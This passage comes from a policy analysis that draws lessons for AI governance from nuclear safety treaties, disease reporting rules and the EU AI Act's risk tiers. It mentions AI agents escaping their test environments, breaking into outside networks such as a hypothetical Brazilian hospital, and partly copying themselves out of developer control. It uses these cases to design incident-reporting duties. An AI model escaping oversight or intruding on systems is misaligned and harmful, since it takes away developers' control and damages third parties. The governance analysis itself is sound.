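The EU then paid part of the cost because it recognized that the promises were an exceptional burden. It committed €2.85 billion up to 2013, but in 2011 the auditors still found a shortfall of about €2.5 billion. Five years later they put the cost of decommissioning at no less than €5.7 billion and possibly as much as €11.4 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Worrying financing delays and deficits in projects to dismantle nuclear power stations*. Not all of this cost came from closing early, because the owners would eventually have had to dismantle the plants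 anyway. The EU's money probably made the condition easier to accept, but membership was the larger reward.

Ukraine had no such offer. It needed the electricity, and the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl were all running again by the end of 1987. A fire put one out of use in 1991. The Ukrainian parliament had planned to close the plant, but changed its mind in 1993. In 1995 the government signed a memorandum with the G7 and the European Commission that tied closure to Western grants and loans, and the last reactor shut down on 15 December 2000. Money and sustained diplomatic pressure therefore explain most of this closure, which came more than fourteen years after the explosion.

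### The amendment that failed after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, governments had a chance to add binding requirements to the convention. Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs.

In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, quoted in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). It would require designers to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminated land outside the plant for a long time. The proposal's second sentence was the contentious one, because it applied the same objectives to existing plants.

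More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least thirty years old. American experts acknowledged that compulsory upgrades might force many older reactors to close. European governments had made their operators improve old plants for years, partly because regulated electricity markets let the companies recover the cost. The United States had relied on cheaper measures, and Bloomberg cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. Russia had favoured compulsory reviews in 2011 but now joined the United States in opposing the amendment. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments, since a rule that suited one company's design might exclude another's.

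The members met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, found no consensus for the amendment, and unanimously adopted a declaration of principles instead. The declaration calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable safety improvements" to old plants in a timely manner. This wording added little, because the 1994 convention already required all reasonably practicable improvements "as a matter of urgency". However, governments also promised to cover the principles in their future reports.

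Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, called the declaration a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety, according to his own inspectorate ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved, and that the resistance was mainly political. In World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, he adds that too many countries would have been unable to ratify the amendment for domestic reasons.

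In this dispute, no government called another an enemy, and all of them said they wanted safe reactors. They had discussed reactor safety as an engineering problem for twenty years. They still refused a binding rule once it threatened plants that some of them wanted to keep.

### How far the cooperation was desecuritized

The cooperation ended state secrecy around some information. Before 1986 the nuclear industry was split along Cold War lines, and the Soviet authorities concealed serious accidents even from their own public. Three years after Chernobyl, foreign operators founded an association in Moscow. Civil reactors had become a shared hazard. This change fits riskification better than a return to ordinary politics, because safety kept its special priority.

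Military nuclear activities mostly stayed as they were. The experts who drafted the 1994 convention limited it to civil power plants on land, so it does not cover submarine reactors or factories for bomb material. The notification convention is broader and covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but it does not list nuclear weapons, and states may choose whether to report accidents with them. Governments could be open about power stations partly because they did not have to disclose the same information about their arsenals.

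Relations between the superpowers were also improving for other reasons. Before the accident, Gorbachev had already met Ronald Reagan in Geneva, in November 1985, and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, in January 1986. A different Soviet leader might have sent no one to Vienna. Chernobyl probably strengthened Gorbachev's case for openness, but relations had begun to improve before it, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the calm technical exchanges.

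Alarm about accidents also helped nuclear operators cooperate, even without an enemy. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the 1994 conference that an accident anywhere would damage public confidence in nuclear power everywhere. Italians had voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its remaining plants. Lord Marshall, WANO's first chairman, told its founders, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The Los Angeles Times reported that the founders wanted to improve the industry's public image as well as prevent accidents.

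The technical relationship has survived Russia's war in Ukraine, but more than three decades of peer review did not prevent Russian troops from occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. WANO kept its centre in Moscow. Its departing chairman, Tom Mitchell, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that the industry had "remained united" around safety, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

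### Which of these conditions AI shares

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences show which policies are unlikely to transfer. Chernobyl had several features that helped governments cooperate, and AI has few of them.

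Everyone could see that Chernobyl had happened, and its fallout reached many countries, so governments did not have to agree on a forecast before they acted. AI agents broke into outside networks in 2026, but those incidents displaced nobody, and governments still disagree about whether they were early signs of something much worse. A serious AI accident might end that disagreement. But governments might still argue about whether the software failed, someone misused it or a foreign state was responsible, whereas nobody could blame Chernobyl on an attack.

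Governments could also separate civil power stations from military nuclear facilities. Separating civil from military AI would be much harder, because the same general-purpose model can help a hospital schedule surgery and help an army choose targets. If an AI convention exempted military systems, as the 1994 convention does, a government could shield almost any model from review by letting its armed forces use it. If the convention covered military systems, the armed forces would probably object.

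Engineers understood why an RBMK was dangerous, at least after the 1992 revision. They could change the control rods and the fuel, and identify designs that no modification would make acceptable. The European Commission's list of reactors to close depended on that knowledge. Nobody can yet judge an AI model as reliably from its design. A regulator can test how the model behaves, but a developer that disliked the result could reasonably ask whether a little more training would fix the problem.

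AI has the advantage of involving fewer organizations. In 1989 about 150 bodies ran the world's nuclear plants, and fewer companies than that can build a frontier model today. But once a developer has published a model, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, whereas a reactor stays where it is built. An association of developers could therefore include almost everyone who makes frontier models and still exclude most of the people who use the published ones.

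The difference in commercial interest may matter most for peer review. Most electricity companies do not compete with plants in other countries, so a Hungarian operator loses little by showing French visitors what went wrong. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and a visitor from a rival laboratory could learn trade secrets along with safety lessons. Some developers may share the nuclear operators' fear that one disaster would ruin them all, but others could hope to gain customers from a competitor's accident. Nuclear companies behaved similarly where they did compete, as when reactor manufacturers lobbied over the Swiss amendment.

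A lack of trust can also limit safety cooperation. Hatz summarizes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical contact that risked exposing each side's sensitive information. AI safety methods that depend on access to a model's inner workings look more like the complex kind. A duty to report accidents would require much less access, so it is probably the part of the nuclear precedent that governments could copy first.

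### What an AI notification duty would have to define

Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Brazil. A convention would have to settle in advance whether the Americans had to report this, how soon, and to whom.

The nuclear convention defines an event by listing the facilities it covers and then describing the effect that triggers the duty. An AI convention could list systems above a certain level of computing power or capability. The list should include unreleased models, since the agent in this example escaped during a test. The duty could apply when a system has acted outside its developer's control or been stolen, and harm has reached another country or probably will. A severity scale, which standards committees might write, could set the minimum level of harm. The ruthenium episode shows the risk of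 leaving that minimum vague.

Hatz also cites a proposal by Ortega that developers decide beforehand which kinds of event they must report. A company that decides during an incident has a strong incentive to conclude that nothing reportable has happened. Governments would also have to decide whether to include military systems. They could copy the nuclear wording and cover any listed model, whoever runs it, but voluntary reporting of military incidents is a more likely compromise.

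"Forthwith" worked tolerably as a deadline for reactors, because operators usually notice an explosion and neighbours soon detect the fallout. An AI developer might discover the Brazilian intrusion weeks later. The deadline should therefore run from when its staff have good reason to suspect an incident, even if they have not yet proved it. The rule would need two deadlines, because the company knows first but only its government can notify other states. For illustration, the company might have 24 hours and the government another 24. A copied agent could spread a long way in two days, so some incidents would need a faster warning.

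The first message could be short, as it is for nuclear accidents. The Americans would report the type of system, the time, the network involved and whether the agent was still active. They could send the cause, the agent's methods and advice on stopping it when investigators knew more.

Deciding whom to notify is harder than it was after Chernobyl. Weather forecasts show which countries lie in the path of fallout, but the flaw that let the agent into one hospital may exist in any hospital that uses the same software. If the Americans sent every government a full description of the flaw, someone could use it to attack other hospitals before their staff had repaired it. The Americans could instead send every member a brief warning and give the technical details at once to the Brazilian authorities and the software's maker. The nuclear rule lets recipients use information freely unless the sender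 marks it as confidential. For AI incidents, it would probably be safer to keep information confidential by default until the repair was ready.

No agency relays warnings about AI incidents as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. Governments could begin with a list of contact points and notify one another directly. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would connect only those two governments, so a country such as Brazil would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

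An AI incident also leaves no fallout for a neighbour to measure. If the company said nothing, the Brazilians might never learn where the intruder came from, so the duty to report would depend on domestic laws that punished concealment and let investigators examine the company's records. Even then, a company could fully comply with these requirements and restart the same agent soon afterwards.

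## Public health: how disease became a security issue

Health ministries, too, depend on other governments to report dangers they cannot detect themselves. Foreign monitoring stations cannot pick up a new virus from a distance, so the first warning usually comes from doctors and laboratories where people are falling ill. Several writers on AI have therefore looked to public health for ways to report incidents and prepare for worse ones. By the time they did, governments were already treating much of public health as a matter of national security.

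### What AI policy could take from public health

Public health officials collect reports of disease, a practice they call surveillance, and look for unusual patterns early enough to act. They protect whole populations through measures such as vaccination. They also help countries with weak clinics and laboratories, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to all the others. In the earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into a Brazilian hospital, the same approach would also mean paying for software repairs that poorer hospitals could not afford.

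*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that severe incidents are bound to happen eventually in systems as complex as these, and that audits before release will miss some of the causes. This is a reason to keep monitoring AI systems after release.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the methods of disease surveillance. A raw count of incidents can mislead, because if reports double while use of a system quadruples, the risk per use has halved. Reports also rise when journalists take an interest. Abraham and colleagues therefore assign each type of harm to one of six phases. The first three are no recorded cases, rare cases and rapid spread. In the fourth, the harm has settled at a high level without being controlled, and in the last two, controls are working. A rare harm might call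 for early-warning monitoring, and a spreading one for compulsory reports and audits.

The researchers tested this approach on self-driving cars, because California makes companies report test collisions and miles driven. In a separate database built from press stories, they found 75 incidents in more than ten years, reported after an average delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistical models were inadequate for judging the risk from such data, and that a panel of experts should choose the phase with help from the models. The result is modest, but health officials also have to make decisions before the data are complete.

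Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, focuses more on preparation. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, he bases his idea for an AI office on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. The AI office would settle which agency does what, run drills and keep the president informed. In one of his drills, a whistleblower reveals that an AI model already in use can help develop a new biological weapon, and officials have a short time to intervene.

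Wasil writes about "national security threats" throughout, which shows that an author can borrow from public health and still use the language of security. The office he admired has also received less attention over time. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures over the summer had left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness.

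Chinese leaders use similar language. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", and notes that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

### AIDS at the Security Council

In July 2000 the UN Security Council warned in resolution 1308 that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, might pose a risk to stability and security. Most of the practical measures it requested were for peacekeepers, such as better training and voluntary testing.

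Stefan Elbe, an international relations scholar at the University of Sussex, has argued both for and against treating AIDS as a security issue. He wanted governments to recognize the security side of AIDS so that their response would match the size of the epidemic. He also thought armed forces could help reduce transmission, because soldiers had a high risk of infection and spread the virus. But in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* he warned that describing AIDS in security terms could shift the response to military and intelligence organizations with the power to override the liberties of people with HIV. States might spend AIDS money on their soldiers and elites first. Talk of an overwhelming threat could also make it harder for people with the virus to lead ordinary lives.

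Governments then set up a global fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in 2002, and in 2003 George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion on AIDS over five years. But Bush called his plan "a work of mercy", so the money may have come as much from compassion as from fear. Rushton doubts that the resolution made AIDS a security issue, since UN bodies did not come to treat the disease mainly as one. AIDS is therefore weak evidence that a health problem needs a security label to attract money.

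### A duty to report outbreaks

Chinese officials concealed early cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. Governments responded by adopting revised International Health Regulations in 2005. The regulations now require 196 countries to report public health events of international importance, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. They must also report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. They have 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notification. The WHO can also act on press reports and ask a government to confirm them, which makes concealment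 harder.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar shortcut for AI. The theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, would immediately start international escalation, before anyone had confirmed harm. The scheme would exclude military uses, whereas the health regulations cover outbreaks regardless of cause.

A government that reports an outbreak risks losing tourists and exports. The regulations are meant to limit that loss, and WHO's *Reporting events* includes avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade" in their purpose. But the WHO cannot penalize a country that closes its border anyway. The same page describes reporting as a way to strengthen "global health security", a phrase that many poorer countries had come to distrust. They suspected they were expected to watch for the diseases rich countries feared,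 and would get little help with the ones that caused most deaths among their own people.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing a virus

H5N1, a bird flu that occasionally infects people, alarmed Western governments in 2005 and 2006. Barack Obama, then a new senator, co-wrote an article that presented it as a national security threat, and a British government office called it as serious a threat as terrorism. Elbe (2010), in *Haggling over viruses*, credits this alarm with pandemic plans in more than 140 countries, though many never tested them, and with $2.7 billion in pledges from donors, who had paid out $1.5 billion by 2008.

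The alarm also led countries to compete for medicine. In 2005 Indonesia, which already had human cases, tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, later wrote that she could not get any because Western countries with no cases were stockpiling it. Australia and Thailand shared some of theirs.

Indonesia was meanwhile sending virus samples to a WHO laboratory network free of charge. In 2006 a journalist told Supari that an Australian company was trying to develop a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The network had given companies samples without Indonesia's consent, which Indonesia said broke the WHO's guidelines. Companies then offered Indonesia the vaccines at prices it considered unaffordable.

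Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples in December 2006. It had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, so other governments now knew much less about how the virus was changing. Supari wrote that she felt happy when she learned that the Indonesian strain was unusually virulent, because it meant "bargaining power!" In February 2007 the WHO offered her a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She rejected the offer as charity and demanded that any country supplying a virus have a right to share in the benefits. Mike Leavitt, the American health secretary, replied that world health should not be "the subject of barter".

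A US Navy medical laboratory in Indonesia made the distrust worse. Supari suspected that samples were leaving the country through it, and she accused the United States of using them to develop biological weapons, a charge Elbe calls outlandish. The laboratory later closed.

Virus sharing had been routine technical work for more than half a century. In Elbe's account, securitization disrupted it in two ways. The rush for medicine showed poorer countries how little of it they would get in a pandemic, and Western fear made Indonesia's samples valuable enough to bargain with. He qualifies this by noting that Supari had domestic political reasons for her stand, that no other country formally stopped sharing, and that nobody withheld samples of the H1N1 flu in 2009.

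Vaccine would have been scarce, and health ministries would have competed for it, even if no one had treated the virus as a security threat. Consultants estimated in 2009 that factories could make 2.5 billion doses in the first year and would need four years to meet world demand. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler examine framing disease as a risk instead, with an emphasis on social vulnerability. A risk frame might have drawn more attention to countries without vaccine factories, but others would still have had to give up doses for them.

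In May 2011 the WHO's members agreed on such a bargain, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their output in a pandemic or reserving it at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the network also pay about half its running costs.

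Supari had left office by then, but Indonesia obtained much of what she had demanded. The companies accepted a real cost after a government withheld something they needed. Decades of quiet technical cooperation had not produced a comparable offer. The alarm that damaged virus sharing probably also gave Indonesia the leverage to change the terms of sharing.

### Ebola and COVID-19

Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. On 18 September the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2177, which called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never described a disease outbreak this way. The UN created an emergency health mission the next day, and American and British troops built treatment centres. Even Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that usually avoids working with armies, had asked for military help.

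Many of the American-built centres in Liberia opened after cases had fallen, and several never treated an Ebola patient. That August, Liberian troops enforcing a quarantine in Monrovia had fired on a crowd, and a teenage boy died. Selgelid and Enemark's *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* considers reserving the security label for rapidly spreading pathogens, because that label can lead governments to suspend ordinary rights. Malaria killed far more people that year but was unlikely to spread in Europe or North America, and the Council adopted no such resolution about it.

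In Resolution 2177, the UN Security Council asked states to lift general travel restrictions so that the affected countries would not be isolated. But within weeks, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from those countries.

Surveillance can help turn an outbreak into a security issue. According to *Securitising infectious disease outbreaks*, the securitization of H1N1, Ebola and COVID-19 depended on genetic data that showed politicians what was spreading and where. Better monitoring of AI incidents could alarm governments in the same way, even if the engineers who designed it did not intend that.

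During COVID-19, governments moved with wartime speed. A general helped run the American vaccine programme, and regulators authorized the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Rich countries bought most of the early doses. Governments did not always share information as quickly. In January 2020, Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before anyone published it. South Africa, by contrast, promptly announced the Omicron variant in November 2021. Within days, Britain, the United States and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing.

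The pandemic also contributed to the United States' withdrawal from the WHO. Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, citing the agency's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence from member states. Western News' *U.S. withdrawal from WHO could affect global health* (2026) links the order to his belief that the WHO had favoured China.

The United States completed its departure from the WHO a year later. It had been paying about $680 million a year on average in dues and voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. *US exit from the WHO marks a new era in global health policy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the WHO planned to cut about 2,300 jobs, a quarter of its staff. The United States also lost access to data from other countries that could warn it of a new pandemic, and its officials acknowledged that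 they had not yet worked out how to replace that data.

### An agreement without its central bargain

The WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without American participation. It would extend the exchange at the centre of the influenza framework to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and would get vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, gives the intended terms. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their production. They would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

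The members left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs. The African states want countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and they want users to have obligations from the start. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several routes to access. Both designs include binding contracts. The EU and other industrialized countries fear that strict contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow it down and encourage companies to avoid the system.

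Genetic data make the problem harder than it was in 2006, because a company can begin designing a vaccine from a sequence without receiving a sample. The Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to let users get the sequences anonymously. Anonymous access would make it hard to tell which company owed vaccines to whom.

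The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and now have until May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that their ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text and that they plan three more between January and March. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. The dispute over pathogen sharing was also a factor in Washington's decision to block a separate UN declaration that autumn, according to *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, an outlet strongly opposed to the American government.

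The annex is held up because rich and poor countries haven't agreed on what each side would give up, not because of alarming language. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that delegates from both groups described the September round as calm and pleasant.

### What would persuade a state to report an AI incident

The cases of Indonesia and South Africa suggest that a government shares information more readily when it expects help than when it expects to lose by sharing. An AI incident could put Brazil in Indonesia's position. If an American company's agent broke into a Brazilian hospital, the hospital's records of the attack would help the company find out what went wrong, and Brazil might send them for free. If the company then used the records to build a security product and charged Brazilian hospitals for it, Brazil would have reason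 to keep later records to itself. An agreement could prevent this by promising free repairs, expert help or access to defensive tools to any country that supplies such evidence.

The reporting country may also fear exclusion. A Chinese developer whose model had caused an accident could expect foreign customers to leave and American politicians to demand new restrictions. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the United States and China, therefore says a reporting system would be most feasible if reports were voluntary, confidential and not punished. Under the proposal, each government would have 48 hours to send a short summary.

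Governments can exchange information about incidents with each other without penalties and still punish companies at home for concealing them. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends mandatory reporting of certain incidents as part of a mixed system.

Even if a country is protected from punishment for reporting a faulty AI model, others must still be able to act against the model. Suspending it may be the only way to stop the harm, whereas banning South African travellers did little to stop a variant that had already spread. The response should therefore be limited to the system that failed. Banning one model until its developer has repaired it gives other countries less reason to hide failures than banning every company from the country that reported the fault.

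### How AI differs from a disease

In 1967, when smallpox was killing at least 1.5 million people a year, the United States helped fund and lead a WHO campaign against it, and the Soviet Union supplied large quantities of vaccine. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The two rivals could cooperate without giving up a profitable product, because nobody earns money by keeping smallpox in circulation. But their cooperation did not extend to military policy. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the programme had continued to produce smallpox as a weapon.

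An AI developer makes money from the source of the danger and also controls much of the evidence. A doctor can test a patient for H5N1 without asking a company for access to the virus, but an outside researcher measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs to know how many people use it and for what, and usually only the company has those figures. Abraham and colleagues had no direct measure of deepfake use, comparable to miles driven for cars, so they estimated it from the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site.

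AI incidents are also harder to classify than disease outbreaks. A laboratory can confirm that a patient has Ebola, but officials might disagree about whether an AI incident is an emergency. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a model that has partly copied itself out of its developer's control and done nothing more. Wasil adds that many of the most worrying AI systems do not exist yet, and that dangerous biological research is already regulated and confined to verified facilities.

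Vaccine manufacturers resemble AI companies more than pathogens do, because they compete for profit. They still made commitments under the influenza framework, but they promised only part of their output in a rare emergency, and in return they got access to viruses they needed. An AI developer that withholds a dangerous model gives up its main product, perhaps permanently, and a competitor may sell something similar the next month.

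## Risk tiers in AI laws and international agreements

A developer that withholds a dangerous model would lose less to its competitors if a law put the same conditions on every developer. AI laws often set these conditions through risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the assessed risk rises. Legislators define what the rules cover, sort it into tiers, attach duties to each tier and decide who checks compliance. Severe duties in the top tier can still restrain nobody if no product falls into that tier or if sellers check their own compliance.

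### How the EU sorts uses of AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known AI law with risk tiers. It sorts AI systems mainly by their use, so a single hospital could encounter systems in every tier. Software that scans nurses' faces for signs of boredom would be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs is high-risk. A chatbot that answers visitors' questions must make clear that it is a machine, and the Act sets no special requirements for a spam filter.

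The company that sells the ranking software has most of the duties in the high-risk tier. It has to manage risks throughout the product's life, check its data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Before selling the product, it must also complete a conformity assessment to confirm that the product meets these requirements. For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, the company does this assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems from that list. A company that concludes its product poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the list, can leave the tier if it registers the product and documents its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. A company that stays in the tier still gives up very little, because it can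 sell the product once it has met the requirements.

### A separate class for the most capable models

Sorting AI systems by use does not work well for the large models behind chatbots and agents, since their developers cannot know what every customer will do with them. The EU AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The term covers the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

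The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations and fall into the stricter class, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. The developer of the larger model must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the stricter class. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and any particular threshold is difficult to justify.

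Developers in this class must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

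The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could pay €600 million. Evaluators can get access to source code (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever its developer is based, and can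 fine a company just for refusing a request for information (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What a frontier developer could lose

Suppose an American company wants to release the model from the earlier example, which can break into hospital networks without human help. The AI Office could ask for the company's test results, run its own evaluation and order better safeguards. If the safeguards failed, it could keep the model out of the EU. This restraint would be costly, since the company would lose a very large market, but officials could justify it by the model's danger without describing the United States as an enemy.

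However, the Act does not specify how many successful intrusions are too many. Under the code of practice, the company decides in advance what risk it will accept, and the Commission has to show that this decision was inadequate. The computing power threshold is also not a cap. A developer that trains a model with a hundred times the threshold amount has the same duties as one that has only just crossed it. An order from the Commission would still leave the company free to sell the model outside Europe or keep using it in its own laboratory there.

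Another weakness is that the Act may not cover accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack happened during a safety exercise, and the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, as complaining that Europe had responded to the incident with silence. The Commission could have commented even though it could not have fined anyone that month.

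The AI Office is also small for its task. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission wanted 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organization, thought the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expected its first three to six months of enforcement to shape its later enforcement for years.

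American pressure may influence that tone. After Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If an EU official writes to an American developer about biological risk, the White House may treat the letter as part of a trade dispute, even though the official is applying a product rule.

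### What the EU postponed

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

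Legislators gave practical reasons for the postponement: technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and companies would have had to comply at high cost without knowing exactly what compliance meant. Negotiators had hoped to agree on the postponement in April, but a disagreement about the regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

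Besides giving some companies more time, the amendment reduced what the high-risk rules cover. It clarified that software which only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function, so fewer products will count as high-risk. It also moved machinery to a separate law, which must include comparable requirements by August 2028. And a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change. This exemption is odd for a safety law because it rewards companies for launching early and then leaving the design unchanged.

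The amendment was not a general retreat, though. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general date of application did not move and that the Commission got its powers over general-purpose models on time. Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. In January, the Commission had begun investigating X over such images made with its Grok tool.

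Within a year of that scandal, Europe had a new prohibition, while the long-planned duties for hiring software were delayed by sixteen months. Alarm about a visible harm seems to have moved legislators faster than concern about less visible ones. But a ban on such images was also easier to adopt, since it faced little serious opposition and needed no new technical standard, whereas the high-risk duties depend on standards committees that work slowly. The case therefore gives modest support to the view that risk management needs some alarm to sustain it. Here the alarm was about harm to women and children in ordinary life and did not depend on a foreign enemy.

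### Expert rules inside a fortress

Lingevičius interprets the policy behind these rules as riskification, based on EU documents from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with officials and advisers. He also found that the documents present AI itself as an opponent. The EU worries that machines will take decisions away from people and wants to keep humans in control, which he calls "agentic security". Requirements for human oversight come from this concern.

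He describes the EU's method as technocratization, in which officials reuse tools from fields such as climate policy, present expert assessment as neutral, and divide the work among agencies, national authorities and companies. This gives the public less chance to argue about choices that remain political. In the assessments he examined, the criteria for judging a risk mostly repeated broad principles such as fairness and accountability, and did not provide measurements that could replace those choices.

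Police use of facial recognition is an example of such a choice. The Act bans live identification of people in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack. Amnesty International accused the EU of putting industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights. No calculation could settle that disagreement, because the two sides weigh privacy and policing differently.

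Lingevičius also sees the EU's technocratic approach to AI as a choice. The EU has presented cyberterrorism, migration and organized crime as security threats, so it could have done the same with AI. It didn't, partly because a technical model is easier to offer to other countries than a political one.

Yet the same documents draw a boundary around Europe. Lingevičius compares the EU to a fortress because it requires anyone entering its market to obey its rules, wants to depend less on foreign powers, and tries to persuade others to adopt its approach. The European Parliament warned in 2022 that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. A Council official told Lingevičius that Europe was building a fortress to be independent of everyone. A Commission official denied this, but also called agreement with China on digital policy "a lost cause".

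The fortress is Lingevičius's interpretation, and the Commission official's denial counts against it. He also treats the EU as a single actor, although its institutions and member states often disagree. His evidence consists of what people wrote and said, so it cannot show whether the boundary made other governments less willing to cooperate. It is good evidence for the narrower point that a government can write about risk, expertise and human rights while deciding which countries it regards as partners, and that the calm language does not make that decision more welcoming.

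### Agreements outside the EU

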